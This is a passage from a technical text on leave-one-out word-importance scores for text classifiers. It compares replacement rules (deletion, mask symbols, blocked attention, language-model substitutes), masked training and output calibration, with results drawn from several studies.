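| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Sentence pairs, "implies" | 76.4 | 27.7 |
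| Sentence pairs, "neither" | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| Sentence pairs, "contradicts" | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Questions about a photograph | 76.1 | 40.6 |

In another test, people saw the original next to two shortened versions, one made by input reduction and one by removing words at random, and chose each shortened version about equally often. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident because they are never trained to lower their confidence on meaningless input.

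This result should worry anyone who uses leave-one-out, but it has limits. Input reduction searches for texts on which the model's prediction stays the same, so it could find one even if the prediction changes on most fragments. Feng and colleagues also widened the search, keeping several candidates at each step to find the shortest texts. The models still had the full paragraph, the other sentence or the photograph, so they were not classifying "did" alone. People's accuracy on the "neither" pairs hardly fell, so some of the reduced sentences can't have been much worse than the originals. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where no second text remains, but give no figures.

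Input reduction, together with Kim and colleagues' comma example, shows that occlusion scores can be too high or too low, so no fixed correction can repair both errors. An unfamiliar symbol lowers the classifier's confidence, which makes an unimportant token's score too high. Overconfidence on a fragment keeps the classifier's output high after an important word is removed, which makes that word's score too low.

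The scores can also change abruptly as more words are removed. In one example, the question was which company won free advertisement due to a QuickBooks contest. After Feng and colleagues had removed "contest", leave-one-out ranked "advertisement" as the most important word. They then removed "QuickBooks", the lowest-ranked word, and "advertisement" dropped to last place. The interactions described earlier could cause such a change, as could the classifier's reaction to an increasingly broken question, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

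### Do newer models behave the same way?

Feng and colleagues' models lacked the extensive pretraining on general text that is now standard. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) repeated the procedure with two pretrained models, BERT and XLNet, on six sets of questions. Depending on the set, the questions averaged between 8 and 19 words before reduction and between 1 and 3 after. On SQuAD, BERT was more confident about the reduced question than the original in 85% of cases. People answered only 32% of BERT's reduced questions exactly right, compared with 82% of the originals.

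They doubt that overconfidence is the whole explanation. Other research had found that pretrained models recognise unfamiliar inputs better than older models do, yet their reduced questions were just as short. Models trained on different datasets also did better on the reduced questions than on questions cut at random to the same length, closing nearly half of the gap between random cuts and full questions. The surviving words may therefore carry a real signal that people don't recognise, in which case some scores that look absurd are faithful.

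Their results also bear on Hase and colleagues' worry about seeds. When Longpre and colleagues trained models with different seeds and reduced the same questions, the sets of surviving words overlapped by 57% on average, compared with 14% for random cuts. (The overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined, allowing for repeats.) Two models that each keep two words and have one in common overlap by 33%. An average of 57% leaves room for a good deal of disagreement, so the seed matters, though it clearly doesn't determine everything. The agreement could also come from the model prior, because models of the same type share one.

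Later studies have used methods similar to input reduction for other purposes. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) takes a classifier based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and masks words step by step until its prediction changes. It then uses the last fragment before the change to look for shortcuts that the classifier has learned. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortens the worked examples in prompts for large language models. Depending on the model, it removed between 44% and 86% of the characters without changing the content of the output. However, worked examples repeat the same pattern several times, so a prompt can still make sense with most of them removed.

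In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions with whole classes of words missing. Accuracy fell when they deleted prepositions, articles and similar small words, and fell much further, in some cases below 10%, when they kept little more than nouns and numbers. The models also tended to write longer answers to the shortened questions. Current models are therefore sensitive to missing words in general, but Adeyemi and colleagues chose which words to delete by grammatical class and did not search for fragments that keep the answer the same. A model could fail on most fragments and still answer a few meaningless ones with confidence. No one seems to have directly repeated Feng and colleagues' experiment on current large language models, so we don't know whether they would still answer "did".

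### One deletion compared with many

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much deleting a single token usually affects a classifier. They trained BERT classifiers on three datasets: SST (film reviews), e-SNLI (sentence pairs) and MultiRC (questions about long passages). They then compared accuracy on the full texts with accuracy after deleting one token, and with accuracy on the versions LIME produces, which are missing about half their tokens.

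| | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per text, roughly | 20 | 24 | 299 |
| Accuracy on full texts | 87.83% | 90.92% | 69.10% |
| Drop after deleting one token | 3.52 points | 4.92 points | 1.10 points |
| Drop on LIME's versions | 16.38 points | 25.74 points | 17.85 points |

Pham and colleagues conclude that one missing word rarely disturbs a classifier much, and they question whether leave-one-out needs more realistic texts. This seems right for the average deletion. Leave-one-out's texts are much closer to normal than LIME's.

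The remedies for interactions therefore involve a trade-off. KernelSHAP and SPEX also run the classifier on texts with many words missing, so using them to find redundant words means relying more on the classifier's behaviour on fragments. The table can't show how much of the accuracy lost on LIME's texts is due to unfamiliarity, though, because half a review contains less information than a whole one, and people would misjudge more of them too. Hooker and colleagues describe this ambiguity.

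A small average drop in accuracy also doesn't show that each token's score is sound. Accuracy changes only when a label changes, while the scores measure changes in probability. In Kim and colleagues' example, the comma got a misleading score of 0.089, though deleting it came nowhere near changing the label. Suppose that deleting any word from a favourable review breaks the grammar, and that this alone lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.10. A review at 0.95 falls to 0.85 and stays positive. Only reviews between 0.50 and 0.60 would change class, and a confident classifier puts few reviews in that range. Accuracy would hardly change, but every word's score, including that of "the", would be 0.10 too high.

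The drop in accuracy is also a net figure. If 5% of deletions turn a correct label into a wrong one and 1.5% do the reverse, accuracy falls by 3.5 points, although 6.5% of deletions changed the label. A review of 20 tokens has 20 shortened versions, so a drop of 3.52 points means about 0.7 fewer correct labels per review. Some of these changes are legitimate, because deleting "not" should change the label. But changes caused by broken grammar also produce high scores, and a coloured display draws attention to the words with high scores.

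Overconfidence doesn't reduce accuracy. Feng and colleagues' models kept the right answer on every reduced example, so those fragments would look harmless by Pham and colleagues' measure. A classifier that gives the same output whichever words are missing would show no drop in accuracy, and every word would get a leave-one-out score of zero.

A user who can't retrain the classifier can still check the scores of words that should hardly matter. If "the", "a" and the full stop score about as high as the adjectives in a film review, the classifier is probably reacting to the damage that removing a word does to the sentence. This check needs no extra runs, but it doesn't work for tasks such as identifying an author, where small words and punctuation are often real evidence. It also can't detect an important word whose score is too low.

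## What to put in the place of the removed word

The choice of replacement rule can change the scores considerably. Harbecke and Alt scored the words of many sentences under several rules and averaged the correlations between the resulting scores. Scores from deleting a word and scores from replacing it with a language model's suggestions had an average correlation of 0.60 for a classifier of sentence pairs, 0.52 for a classifier of film reviews, and only 0.25 for a classifier that judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Deleting a word often makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, while a fitting substitute usually doesn't. Even for film reviews, two people who explain the same classifier under different rules would often highlight different words.

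### What the model receives

| Rule | What stands at the word's place | Positions of later words | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing, the gap closes | Move back | Text |
| Unknown symbol | The symbol for words outside the vocabulary | Unchanged | Tokens |
| Mask symbol | The symbol for a hidden word | Unchanged | Tokens |
| Padding symbol | The filler for short texts | Unchanged | Tokens |
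| Zero vector | A vector of zeros | Unchanged | Model internals |
| Blocked attention | The word, but no other position can read it | Unchanged | Model internals |
| Sampled substitute | Another word | Usually unchanged | Text and a language model |

Deleting the word requires the least access to the model, so it works with any hosted model. It also shifts every later word to an earlier position, which can affect the output of transformers, the networks behind both BERT and chatbots, because their input includes each word's position.

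Blocked attention avoids this shift. In a transformer, each position updates its representation with an average of information from other positions, weighted by attention. Hase and colleagues remove a token by setting its entry in the attention mask to zero, which stops the other positions from using its information. The remaining computation is the same as after deletion, except that the other words keep their original position numbers. Some software derives the position numbers from the attention mask, in which case blocked attention and deletion give the same result.

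In a simple network, a zero vector adds nothing to a weighted sum. BERT, however, adds a position vector to each word's vector and rescales the result to a standard size, so the next layer still receives a full-strength signal that doesn't correspond to any word. Another option is the padding symbol. Kim and colleagues call its use "zero erasure" because it is token number zero in their vocabulary, but its vector need not consist of zeros. Padding normally stands at the end of a text, where the attention mask hides it, so a classifier has rarely been trained on it in mid-sentence.

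The unknown symbol is rare in training because modern tokenizers split unfamiliar words into known pieces. BERT's pretraining includes the mask symbol, but decoder models usually have no such symbol. A decoder without one processes "[MASK]" as ordinary text.

### A comparison on BERT and RoBERTa

Hase and colleagues measured how five of these rules affect classifiers' accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on SNLI's sentence pairs and SST-2's film reviews. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens, using the same tokens for every rule, and recorded the accuracy. A smaller loss of accuracy suggests that the altered texts are more like the classifier's training data.

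Blocked attention and the mask symbol preserved accuracy best. The better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2 for BERT, and by up to 5.48 on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask symbol for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa. If deletion and blocked attention differ only in the position numbers of the remaining words, then closing the gap left by the removed word accounts for all of deletion's extra loss.

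Judging by this result, BERT and RoBERTa also benefit from having seen the mask symbol in their original training. Kim and colleagues left the symbol out of their tests because it never appears while a classifier learns its task, so they expected it to be as foreign as the other symbols. That objection still holds for a recurrent or convolutional network trained from scratch on labelled texts, because such a network has never processed the symbol.

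Accuracy under the fifth rule, which averages over substitutes from a language model, was often more than 10 points lower than under the best rule, but this is poor evidence that the substitutes produce strange texts. When BERT has to fill in half a review, it may add fluent praise to a complaint, and the classifier is then right to label the new text "positive". The other rules remove words without adding any opinion, so accuracy can measure how foreign their texts are to the classifier. For substitutes, it also measures how often the opinion changed.

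Leave-one-out also removes far less than 20% of most texts. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to replace a single token, accuracy fell slightly less than when they tested deletion.

| Drop in accuracy, in points | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |

Part of this advantage isn't real, because BERT often predicts the original word, and putting the same word back can't reduce accuracy. Its top prediction was the original word for 49% of the tokens in SST, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC.

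### Why the mask symbol suits decoder models less

Delaunay compared deleting a word with replacing it by the mask symbol, typed out as text, on 100 inputs and the smallest of his decoder-based models. The table gives the comprehensiveness (the fall in probability after removing the top-ranked words) for leave-one-out and for a random ranking.

| Texts and question | Leave-one-out, deletion | Leave-one-out, mask | Random, deletion | Random, mask |
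|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, multiple choice | 0.591 | 0.526 | 0.195 | 0.297 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.466 | 0.419 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| Emergency notes, multiple choice | 0.433 | 0.385 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| Emergency notes, yes or no | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.052 | 0.086 |

With the mask symbol, comprehensiveness fell in all four settings for leave-one-out, and also for LIME and the Shapley-based methods. Delaunay takes this as confirmation that the symbol is out-of-distribution for models that were not trained with it. But the fall alone doesn't show whether the symbol made the rankings worse or only weakened the test, which also replaces words with the symbol.

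The random rankings are more informative. Deleting a randomly chosen word lowered the probability by 0.195 on average, and replacing one with the symbol lowered it by 0.297. The drop was also larger with the symbol in the other three settings. The most likely reason is that the symbol itself changes the output. If a text full of symbols pulls the probability towards a middling value, removing unimportant words will lower it too much and removing important words too little. This would explain both changes, and it would make it harder for leave-one-out scores to separate important words from unimportant ones. On the multiple-choice questions about sentence pairs, leave-one-out's lead over the random ranking shrank from 0.396 to 0.229.

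These results come from one model with 0.8 billion parameters, and larger models may handle the symbol better. Still, they fit the results for BERT and RoBERTa, since in both cases the model copes better with the kind of gap its training prepared it for.

### Averaging over substitutes

Fixed symbols and deletion have one thing in common, which is that they produce a single altered text. Marginalisation instead replaces the word with many candidates and averages the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to the candidates that fit the context better:

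a_i = f(x) − Σ p(w | x without i) · f(x with w at position i).

The sum is over the words w in the vocabulary, and p(w | x without i) is the probability that a masked language model assigns to w for the gap. These probabilities depend on the rest of the text, unlike the overall frequencies that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used as weights for tabular data.

In 2020, two groups proposed replacing the removed word with words predicted by a language model. Harbecke and Alt call their version OLM, for occlusion and language modelling. It draws 100 substitutes from BERT for each word and computes the score in probabilities. Kim and colleagues call theirs input marginalisation. They use every word with a likelihood above 0.00001 and rescale these likelihoods to sum to one. They then convert the weighted average of the classifier's outputs to log-odds and subtract it from the log-odds for the full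 text.

In one example, a RoBERTa classifier correctly rates "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Harbecke and Alt list the 16 words that BERT suggested most often in place of "forced". These words make up 43 of the 100 samples.

| Substitutes | Samples | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| familiar, cold, low, old, quiet, yes | 20 | 1.00 |
| young | 2 | 0.99 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
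| ancient | 3 | 0.074 |
| warm, beautiful, nice, perfect, real, sweet, wonderful | 16 | below 0.01 |

The weighted average is (20 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.63 + 3 × 0.074 + about 0.02) / 43, or 0.55. If the full sentence has a probability close to 1, these samples give "forced" a score of about 0.45. The other 57 samples could change that score.

Under deletion, "forced" gets a very low score because "familiar and thoroughly condescending" is still clearly negative. The 0.45 comes almost entirely from substitutes such as "warm" and "beautiful", which turn the sentence into praise. The deletion score therefore shows only that the classifier doesn't need "forced" to reach its decision, while the substitution score shows only that many plausible substitutes would have changed that decision.

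Harbecke and Alt also compute the standard deviation of the outputs, which they call OLM-S. For the listed substitutes it is 0.48. A high value means that the classifier's output depends heavily on which word fills the position. OLM-S describes the position itself, since it doesn't depend on the word the writer chose. The standard deviation can also be used to estimate the noise in the average. With 100 samples, a standard deviation of 0.48 gives the score a standard error of about 0.05.

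Replacing a word with likely alternatives can reveal effects that other rules miss. In a review that describes a film as a bit disappointing, Kim and colleagues found that "bit" counted against the negative class, because substitutes such as "very" would have made the criticism harsher. Replacing "bit" with the padding symbol didn't reveal this effect.

Marginalisation takes more computation than deletion. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so trying every one at every position is impractical. Pham and colleagues use only the ten likeliest words, which cover 81% of the probability on SST-2 and about 90% on their other two datasets. A text of 100 words then takes 1,001 runs of the classifier, plus 100 runs of BERT. However, on SST-2 the scores from ten words correlated at only 0.72 with those from the full procedure.

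### When the language model can guess the word

Pham and colleagues object that marginalisation gives predictable words a score near zero, however much the classifier depends on them. In one of their examples, a review calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. With "stepping" hidden, BERT gives it a probability of 0.9793, compared with 0.0050 for "rolling" and 0.0021 for "casting".

The original word is one of its own substitutes, and it leaves the output unchanged. Write q for its probability and g for the average output with all the other substitutes. The marginalised output is then q·f(x) + (1 − q)·g, and the score becomes

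a_i = (1 − q) · (f(x) − g).

The second factor can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed 1 − q. For "stepping" this limit is 0.021. The word would look irrelevant even if the classifier relied on it alone and every other substitute reduced the probability from 1 to 0.

BERT can often guess the removed word from its context. When its first suggestion was the original word, it gave that word an average probability of between 0.81 and 0.86, from which Pham and colleagues derive an upper limit of about 0.19 for a typical score under marginalisation. In SST, BERT guessed 41% of the words that people mark as important, against 49% of all words. In MultiRC, it guessed the important words slightly more often than the rest. Longer texts make words easier to guess, and MultiRC has the longest texts. The average size of a score there was 0.02 under marginalisation and 0.09 under deletion.

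This limit helps explain a result that seems to favour marginalisation. Kim and colleagues found that words without sentiment scored 0.053 on average with marginalisation, compared with 0.175 with the padding symbol. Some of that improvement is probably real, since the padding symbol inflates scores. But many neutral words are also easy to guess, and marginalisation shrinks their scores whether or not the classifier uses them.

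### Does the limit hold in log-odds?

Pham and colleagues state the limit in probabilities, although they and Kim and colleagues compute the scores in log-odds. On that scale the limit is different. The lowest possible marginalised output is q·f(x), when every other substitute gives a probability of 0, and the largest possible score is

ln[(1 − q·f(x)) / (q·(1 − f(x)))].

This grows without bound as f(x) approaches 1. For "stepping", with q = 0.9793, the limits are as follows.

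| Probability on the full text | Largest score in probability | Largest score in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 1.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.021 | 3.10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.021 | 5.36 |

So the objection is right for an undecided classifier, but it isn't a mathematical limit for a saturated one. Saturation is common. Pham and colleagues print the classifier's confidence for five film reviews, and it is 0.995 or higher in three of them. The other substitutes don't have to be extreme to produce a visible score. If the full text has a probability of 0.999 and the alternatives to "stepping" average 0.5, the score is 2.4, although comparing 0.999 directly with 0.5 would give 6.9.

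Log-odds avoid the limit, but they can let a very unlikely substitute dominate the score. In the earlier example of the comma in "clearly, great fun", BERT gives "not" a likelihood of 0.002. Suppose that a classifier gives the full text 0.9999, that "not" lowers this to 0.10, and that no other substitute has any effect. The comma then scores only 0.002 in probability but 2.9 in log-odds, more than "great" scored in the made-up classifier we started with. A cut-off that excludes "not" would remove the whole score, which may be one reason why ten substitutes and the full list give rather different results.

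The alternative is to convert each output to log-odds before averaging. The comma's score then falls to 0.02, but the factor 1 − q again applies in full. With probabilities clipped to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, "stepping" could not score more than 0.38.

### What a word adds beyond its context

The near-zero scores are correct if they are meant to measure what a word contributes beyond its context. Someone who has read "a good … stone for director Sprecher" learns almost nothing from the missing word. Harbecke and Alt interpret their scores this way, as the value of the information that a unit adds.

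This defence works only if the user wants to know how much information a word adds to its context. The classifier doesn't have BERT's predictions when it processes the full text, and it may rely heavily on a word that BERT could have guessed. Pham and colleagues illustrate this with "hot air balloons", where BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. They replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times, and the score of "hot" stayed near zero each time. As a measure of added information, that score is not an error, since "hot" adds almost nothing to its context for any classifier. But users can learn very little about a classifier from a score that hardly changes when the classifier's last layer is randomized.

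Marginalisation could seriously mislead an auditor of a program that screens job applications. After "Anna has led", a language model may give "she" a probability near one as the next reference to the applicant. If the program marks applicants down for this word, marginalisation in probabilities could still give it a score near zero. Deletion would reveal the effect unless another word also gave away the applicant's sex. Every method that removes one word at a time misses redundant words, and marginalisation also misses words that the language model can reconstruct.

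One fix is to leave the original word out of the average and rescale the other probabilities, which makes the score f(x) − g, without the factor 1 − q. Pham and colleagues reply that the remaining candidates are then implausible, which brings back the unfamiliar texts that marginalisation was supposed to avoid. Their objection holds for "a good rolling stone for director Sprecher", but less so for words with a plausible alternative. In the same review, BERT predicts "for" with a probability of 0.8712 and "to" with 0.0860, so "to" would receive two thirds of the new weight and the sentence would remain readable.

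Another option is to hide "stepping" and "stone" together, so that BERT can't use either to guess the other. Kim and colleagues give a procedure for this that multiplies the probability of a candidate at one position by the probability of a candidate at the other, given the first. Ten candidates at each position make 100 texts per pair of words, so this is practical for a few fixed expressions but not for every pair in a long review. It also scores only the phrase as a whole, not its individual words.

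### Substitutes for decoder models

The model that suggests the substitutes can be different from the classifier. For example, BERT can fill each gap, and a decoder model can classify the resulting texts. Because the two models split text into different tokens, it is easiest to replace whole words and pass on plain text. At the speed Delaunay measured for single calls to Gemma4-8B, explaining a 100-word review with ten substitutes per word takes about 74 seconds, ten times as long as with deletion.

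Using the decoder model itself to suggest the words is harder, because it predicts each token only from the preceding ones. For the first word of "not a bad film", it has no context and could suggest almost anything. To take the later words into account, one can compute the probability of the complete sentence with each candidate in the gap, then rescale the results to sum to one. This works because the probability of a candidate given the words on both sides is proportional to the probability of the complete sentence. It requires an additional run per candidate.

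Asking a chatbot to fill the gap is simpler, but one answer doesn't give a distribution, so the user has to ask repeatedly and count the answers, or give all suggestions equal weight. The request also has to contain the text with the gap, not the original, or the model may just avoid the removed word.

All the comparisons described here between substitutes and other rules used BERT, RoBERTa or older networks. Substitutes should suit decoder models at least as well as a typed mask symbol does, since they are ordinary text, but this is an inference. The objection about predictable words applies equally to decoder models, because the problem comes from the program that suggests the words, not from the classifier.

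### Choosing a rule

For most purposes, the choice depends on the type of model and on what the user wants to know.

| Classifier | Does the output depend on this word? | What does the word add beyond its context? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa and similar models | Mask symbol or blocked attention | Substitutes from a masked language model |
| Decoder model | Deletion | Substitutes from a separate masked language model |
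| Network trained from scratch on labelled texts | Deletion | Substitutes from a separate masked language model |

For BERT, deletion is a reasonable second choice when the software doesn't give access to tokens, because the measured differences come from removing at least a fifth of the text. Zero vectors and padding symbols offer little advantage for transformers. For a classifier that judges grammar, deletion mostly shows which words a sentence needs to be grammatical, so substitutes are more informative. In long documents, where language models can guess most words, marginalised scores may be too small to be useful.

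An audit should not rest on marginalised scores alone, whatever the model. A word that is easy to predict from its context can get a low marginalised score even when the classifier relies on it, so a low score does not prove that the classifier ignores the word. Tests are needed to determine whether marginalised scores are more faithful than deletion scores.

Scoring the top ten words again under a second rule is also worthwhile, and takes only ten more runs if the rule uses one replacement per word. A word that stays near the top under both deletion and the mask symbol probably matters to the classifier. If a comma scores near the top under the first rule but close to zero under the second, its first score was mostly due to the replacement.

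## Making the classifier familiar with missing words

The replacement rules in the last section are all meant to produce a text that the classifier can handle. Developers who can retrain the classifier can instead include texts with missing words in its training data. Adjusting the classifier's output without retraining it takes less work. Both approaches are meant to reduce the part of a score that comes from unfamiliar input, but they can also change what the score measures.

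### Training on fragments

Hase and colleagues call their method counterfactual training, after the altered ("counterfactual") texts that explanations rely on. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label but with tokens removed at random, so that only 5, 10, 20 or 50% remain.

Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.06 points to a loss of 1.46. Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs and has a margin of error of 0.7 to 3.1 points, so the individual differences mean little, but accuracy fell on five of the six.

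When Hase and colleagues repeated their comparison of replacement rules, the retrained classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones on the same fragments. The choice of replacement rule also made almost no difference, though blocked attention still beat zero vectors by 2.23 points with 80% of the tokens removed. This comparison covers only BERT on SNLI's sentence pairs.

The 22.9-point gain is a maximum, and every test removed at least a fifth of the tokens, so leave-one-out probably gains much less. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one token lowered ordinary classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points. The training copies are also a poor match for leave-one-out, because they lack at least half their tokens, while removing one word from a 20-word review takes out only 5%.

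A developer who plans to use only leave-one-out can easily avoid that mismatch by adding copies of the training texts, each with one random token missing. Hase and colleagues used random fragments because running a real explanation method during training could require a thousand times as many model runs. Leave-one-out's altered texts can be made without running the model, because they are the original texts with one token removed.

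### What the classifier learns from a fragment

A masked copy keeps the original label even when the removed words were the reason for it. For example, "Not a bad film" is a positive review, and a copy with "not" masked is still labeled "positive". Hase and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the mask indicates to the classifier that something is missing. The best possible prediction then uses the remaining words and takes into account what the hidden ones might have been.

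Suppose 100 training reviews read "[mask] a bad film" once the first word is hidden. In 10 of them the hidden word is "not" and the label is positive, and in the other 90 it is a word such as "just" and the label is negative. The classifier minimizes its training loss by giving this text a 0.10 probability of being positive. The data therefore determine its response to the mask, whereas an ordinary classifier's response depends partly on its random starting weights.

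Training the classifier on copies with missing words works less well if the words are deleted. Deleting "not" from "not a bad film" leaves "a bad film", which looks just like a real negative review but is still labelled positive. Masking the word or blocking attention to it avoids this confusion because the classifier can detect that a word is missing.

The 0.10 is an average over the words that could fill the gap, weighted by how often each occurs there. For a classifier that fits its training distribution perfectly, the output with token i hidden is

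f(x without i) = Σ p(w | x without i) · f(x with w at position i).

Marginalisation computes this same sum with a language model. Ideal training on gaps would therefore produce marginalised scores with only as much computation as ordinary leave-one-out, but predictable words such as "stepping" would again score near zero. It is unclear how closely real classifiers approach this ideal.

Heavy masking may also teach the classifier to use redundant words. An ordinary classifier can rely on "superb" and ignore "wonderful". A classifier that must also label fragments where only "wonderful" remains has to learn both words, which lowers the score of "superb" in reviews that contain both.

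Hase and colleagues found that removing words had smaller effects after counterfactual training. Deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 36 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, compared with 52 for ordinary classifiers. On film reviews, the drop was 46 points rather than 52. They attribute the difference to ordinary classifiers' erratic confidence on unfamiliar texts, which makes it easy to find a deletion that sharply lowers the probability. The drop would also shrink if counterfactual training taught classifiers to use other clues when some are missing, and these figures can't distinguish the two explanations. Training on copies that are each missing only one word would put much less pressure on the classifier to learn substitutes for every clue.

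### Masking at every rate

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tune RoBERTa with half of each batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, they draw a rate between 0 and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. About one training example in forty then has exactly one masked token if the texts are 20 tokens long, and about one in four hundred if they are 200 tokens long.

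RoBERTa's original training included masks, but fine-tuning on complete texts can make a model lose the ability to handle them. One test is to mask every token in a text. Only the text's length remains, so a classifier that handles masks well should do at least as well as one that always picks the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while those with masked fine-tuning reached it.

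Across 16 datasets, masked fine-tuning did not reduce average performance on complete texts. However, it took about twice as many passes through the training data, and on two synthetic reasoning tasks, up to three out of five runs of the larger model were unstable.

Madsen and colleagues also ran a statistical test for unfamiliar inputs called MaSF, which comes from computer vision:

1. Run the model on randomly masked validation texts and record the distribution of the values inside the network.
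2. Mask the test texts according to an explanation, most important tokens first.
3. Calculate how unusual each text's internal values are, and combine the results into one p-value for the dataset. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a sign of out-of-distribution inputs.

The second step matters because a text missing its most important words might differ systematically from one missing random words. Only masked fine-tuning passed the test consistently.

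On the synthetic task bAbI-2, fully masked texts failed the test even after masked fine-tuning, although accuracy on them was fine. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of fully masked validation texts. Passing the test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the test found no difference. A classifier can respond badly even to a familiar input, so Madsen and colleagues also check its accuracy.

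To compare explanation methods, they masked the top-ranked tokens, scored the rest again, masked the next group, and repeated this until no tokens were left. The table shows how much lower performance was than under random masking, averaged over the whole process. Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a blank input and the text, and beam search looks directly for the most damaging order of masking.

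| Ranking | Film reviews | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Signed leave-one-out comes close to beam search on both tasks. The absolute version does much worse because it also masks words that oppose the predicted class, which helps the classifier keep its prediction.

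These figures make leave-one-out look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the test masks tokens, which is also how leave-one-out scores them, so the method has an advantage over gradients. Second, rescoring the tokens after each round exposes many redundant words, as in the greedy search described earlier, but most users compute the scores only once.

Madsen and colleagues did not run the same comparison on an ordinarily fine-tuned model because they consider the test invalid for a model unfamiliar with masks. That is a fair reason, but it means their claim that masked fine-tuning makes leave-one-out more faithful rests mainly on argument.

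### Correcting the output

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) doubt that retraining is necessary in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They study missingness bias, a systematic distortion of a classifier's predictions when parts of the input are missing. In one example, a classifier detects a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" after they black out irrelevant areas, even though the tumour is still visible.

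The bias can be measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of how often the classifier picks each class on altered inputs from how often it does so on complete ones. For example, if it picks each of four answers equally often on complete questions, but on altered questions picks one half the time and the other three equally often, the bias is 0.14.

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, takes the classifier's logits z for an altered input and replaces them with Wz + b. W is a matrix with one row and one column per class, and b has one number per class, so four classes require 20 numbers. They choose these numbers so that the corrected prediction on an altered input matches the class the classifier picked for the complete input. The fitting problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in an inferior local solution, and fitting takes seconds. They recommend fitting a separate correction for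 each share of missing words.

The text experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, with words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". The figures below measure the remaining bias.

| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deleting the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Blocked attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Retraining on altered texts | 0.170 | 0.152 |
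| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

MCal removes nearly all of the bias, while retraining does little for either set. However, the comparison gives MCal an advantage, because the model was retrained on texts with about half the words missing, whereas MCal used a separate correction for each share of missing words. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal correction for all shares typically does worse than retraining.

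### Could the correction erase real effects?

A low bias by this measure is not always desirable. Suppose 60% of the reviews in a collection are positive and we remove almost every word. The best guess is then "positive" every time, but this counts as a bias of 0.51. A correction could also restore the 60–40 split while assigning the labels to the wrong texts.

The bigger problem is that the fit always targets the class of the complete text, even if the removed words were the reason for that class. The corrected output therefore estimates how likely the classifier was to pick this class for the complete text. With one word missing out of twenty, the class usually stays the same, so the correction should push most outputs towards certainty.

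Suppose removing a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.97 to 0.75, so the word's score is 0.22. If 95% of the shortened reviews with an output near 0.75 come from full reviews that the classifier rated positive, MCal will raise the 0.75 to roughly 0.95. The word's score then drops to 0.02, even though the word did affect the classifier's output.

The damage is limited because MCal applies the same W and b to every text with the same share of words missing, so it can't single out a particular word. With two classes and a correction based on their log-odds, all the shortened versions of a text go through the same straight-line formula. If its slope is positive, the sizes and signs of the words' scores can change, but their order by signed score can't. MCal therefore can't displace the top word or correct a wrong ranking. With more classes, the order can change too.

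Sridhar and colleagues' results are inconclusive. On brain scans, deleting the parts that LIME or SHAP ranked highest lowered the probability less after the correction than before. They interpret this smaller drop as greater robustness. But the drop is the same quantity as comprehensiveness, for which a larger value normally indicates a better explanation. Either removing a bias or erasing real effects would make it smaller.

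Sridhar and colleagues also corrected GPT-4o-mini's outputs on selected MedQA questions. In one question with four drugs as options, the correction raised the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs, and lowered that of "suprapubic", which only describes a location. The new scores look more plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the scores' faithfulness needs further testing.

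Subtracting a constant would be a safer correction for leave-one-out. Most words in a long text have little effect on the output, so the median score in log-odds roughly estimates how much a gap disturbs the classifier, whichever word is missing. Subtracting this median from every score takes no extra runs and doesn't pull the outputs towards the original class. However, it only corrects a disturbance that is about the same for every word, and it is unsuitable for short texts in which most words matter.

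### Masked training as a condition for valid scores

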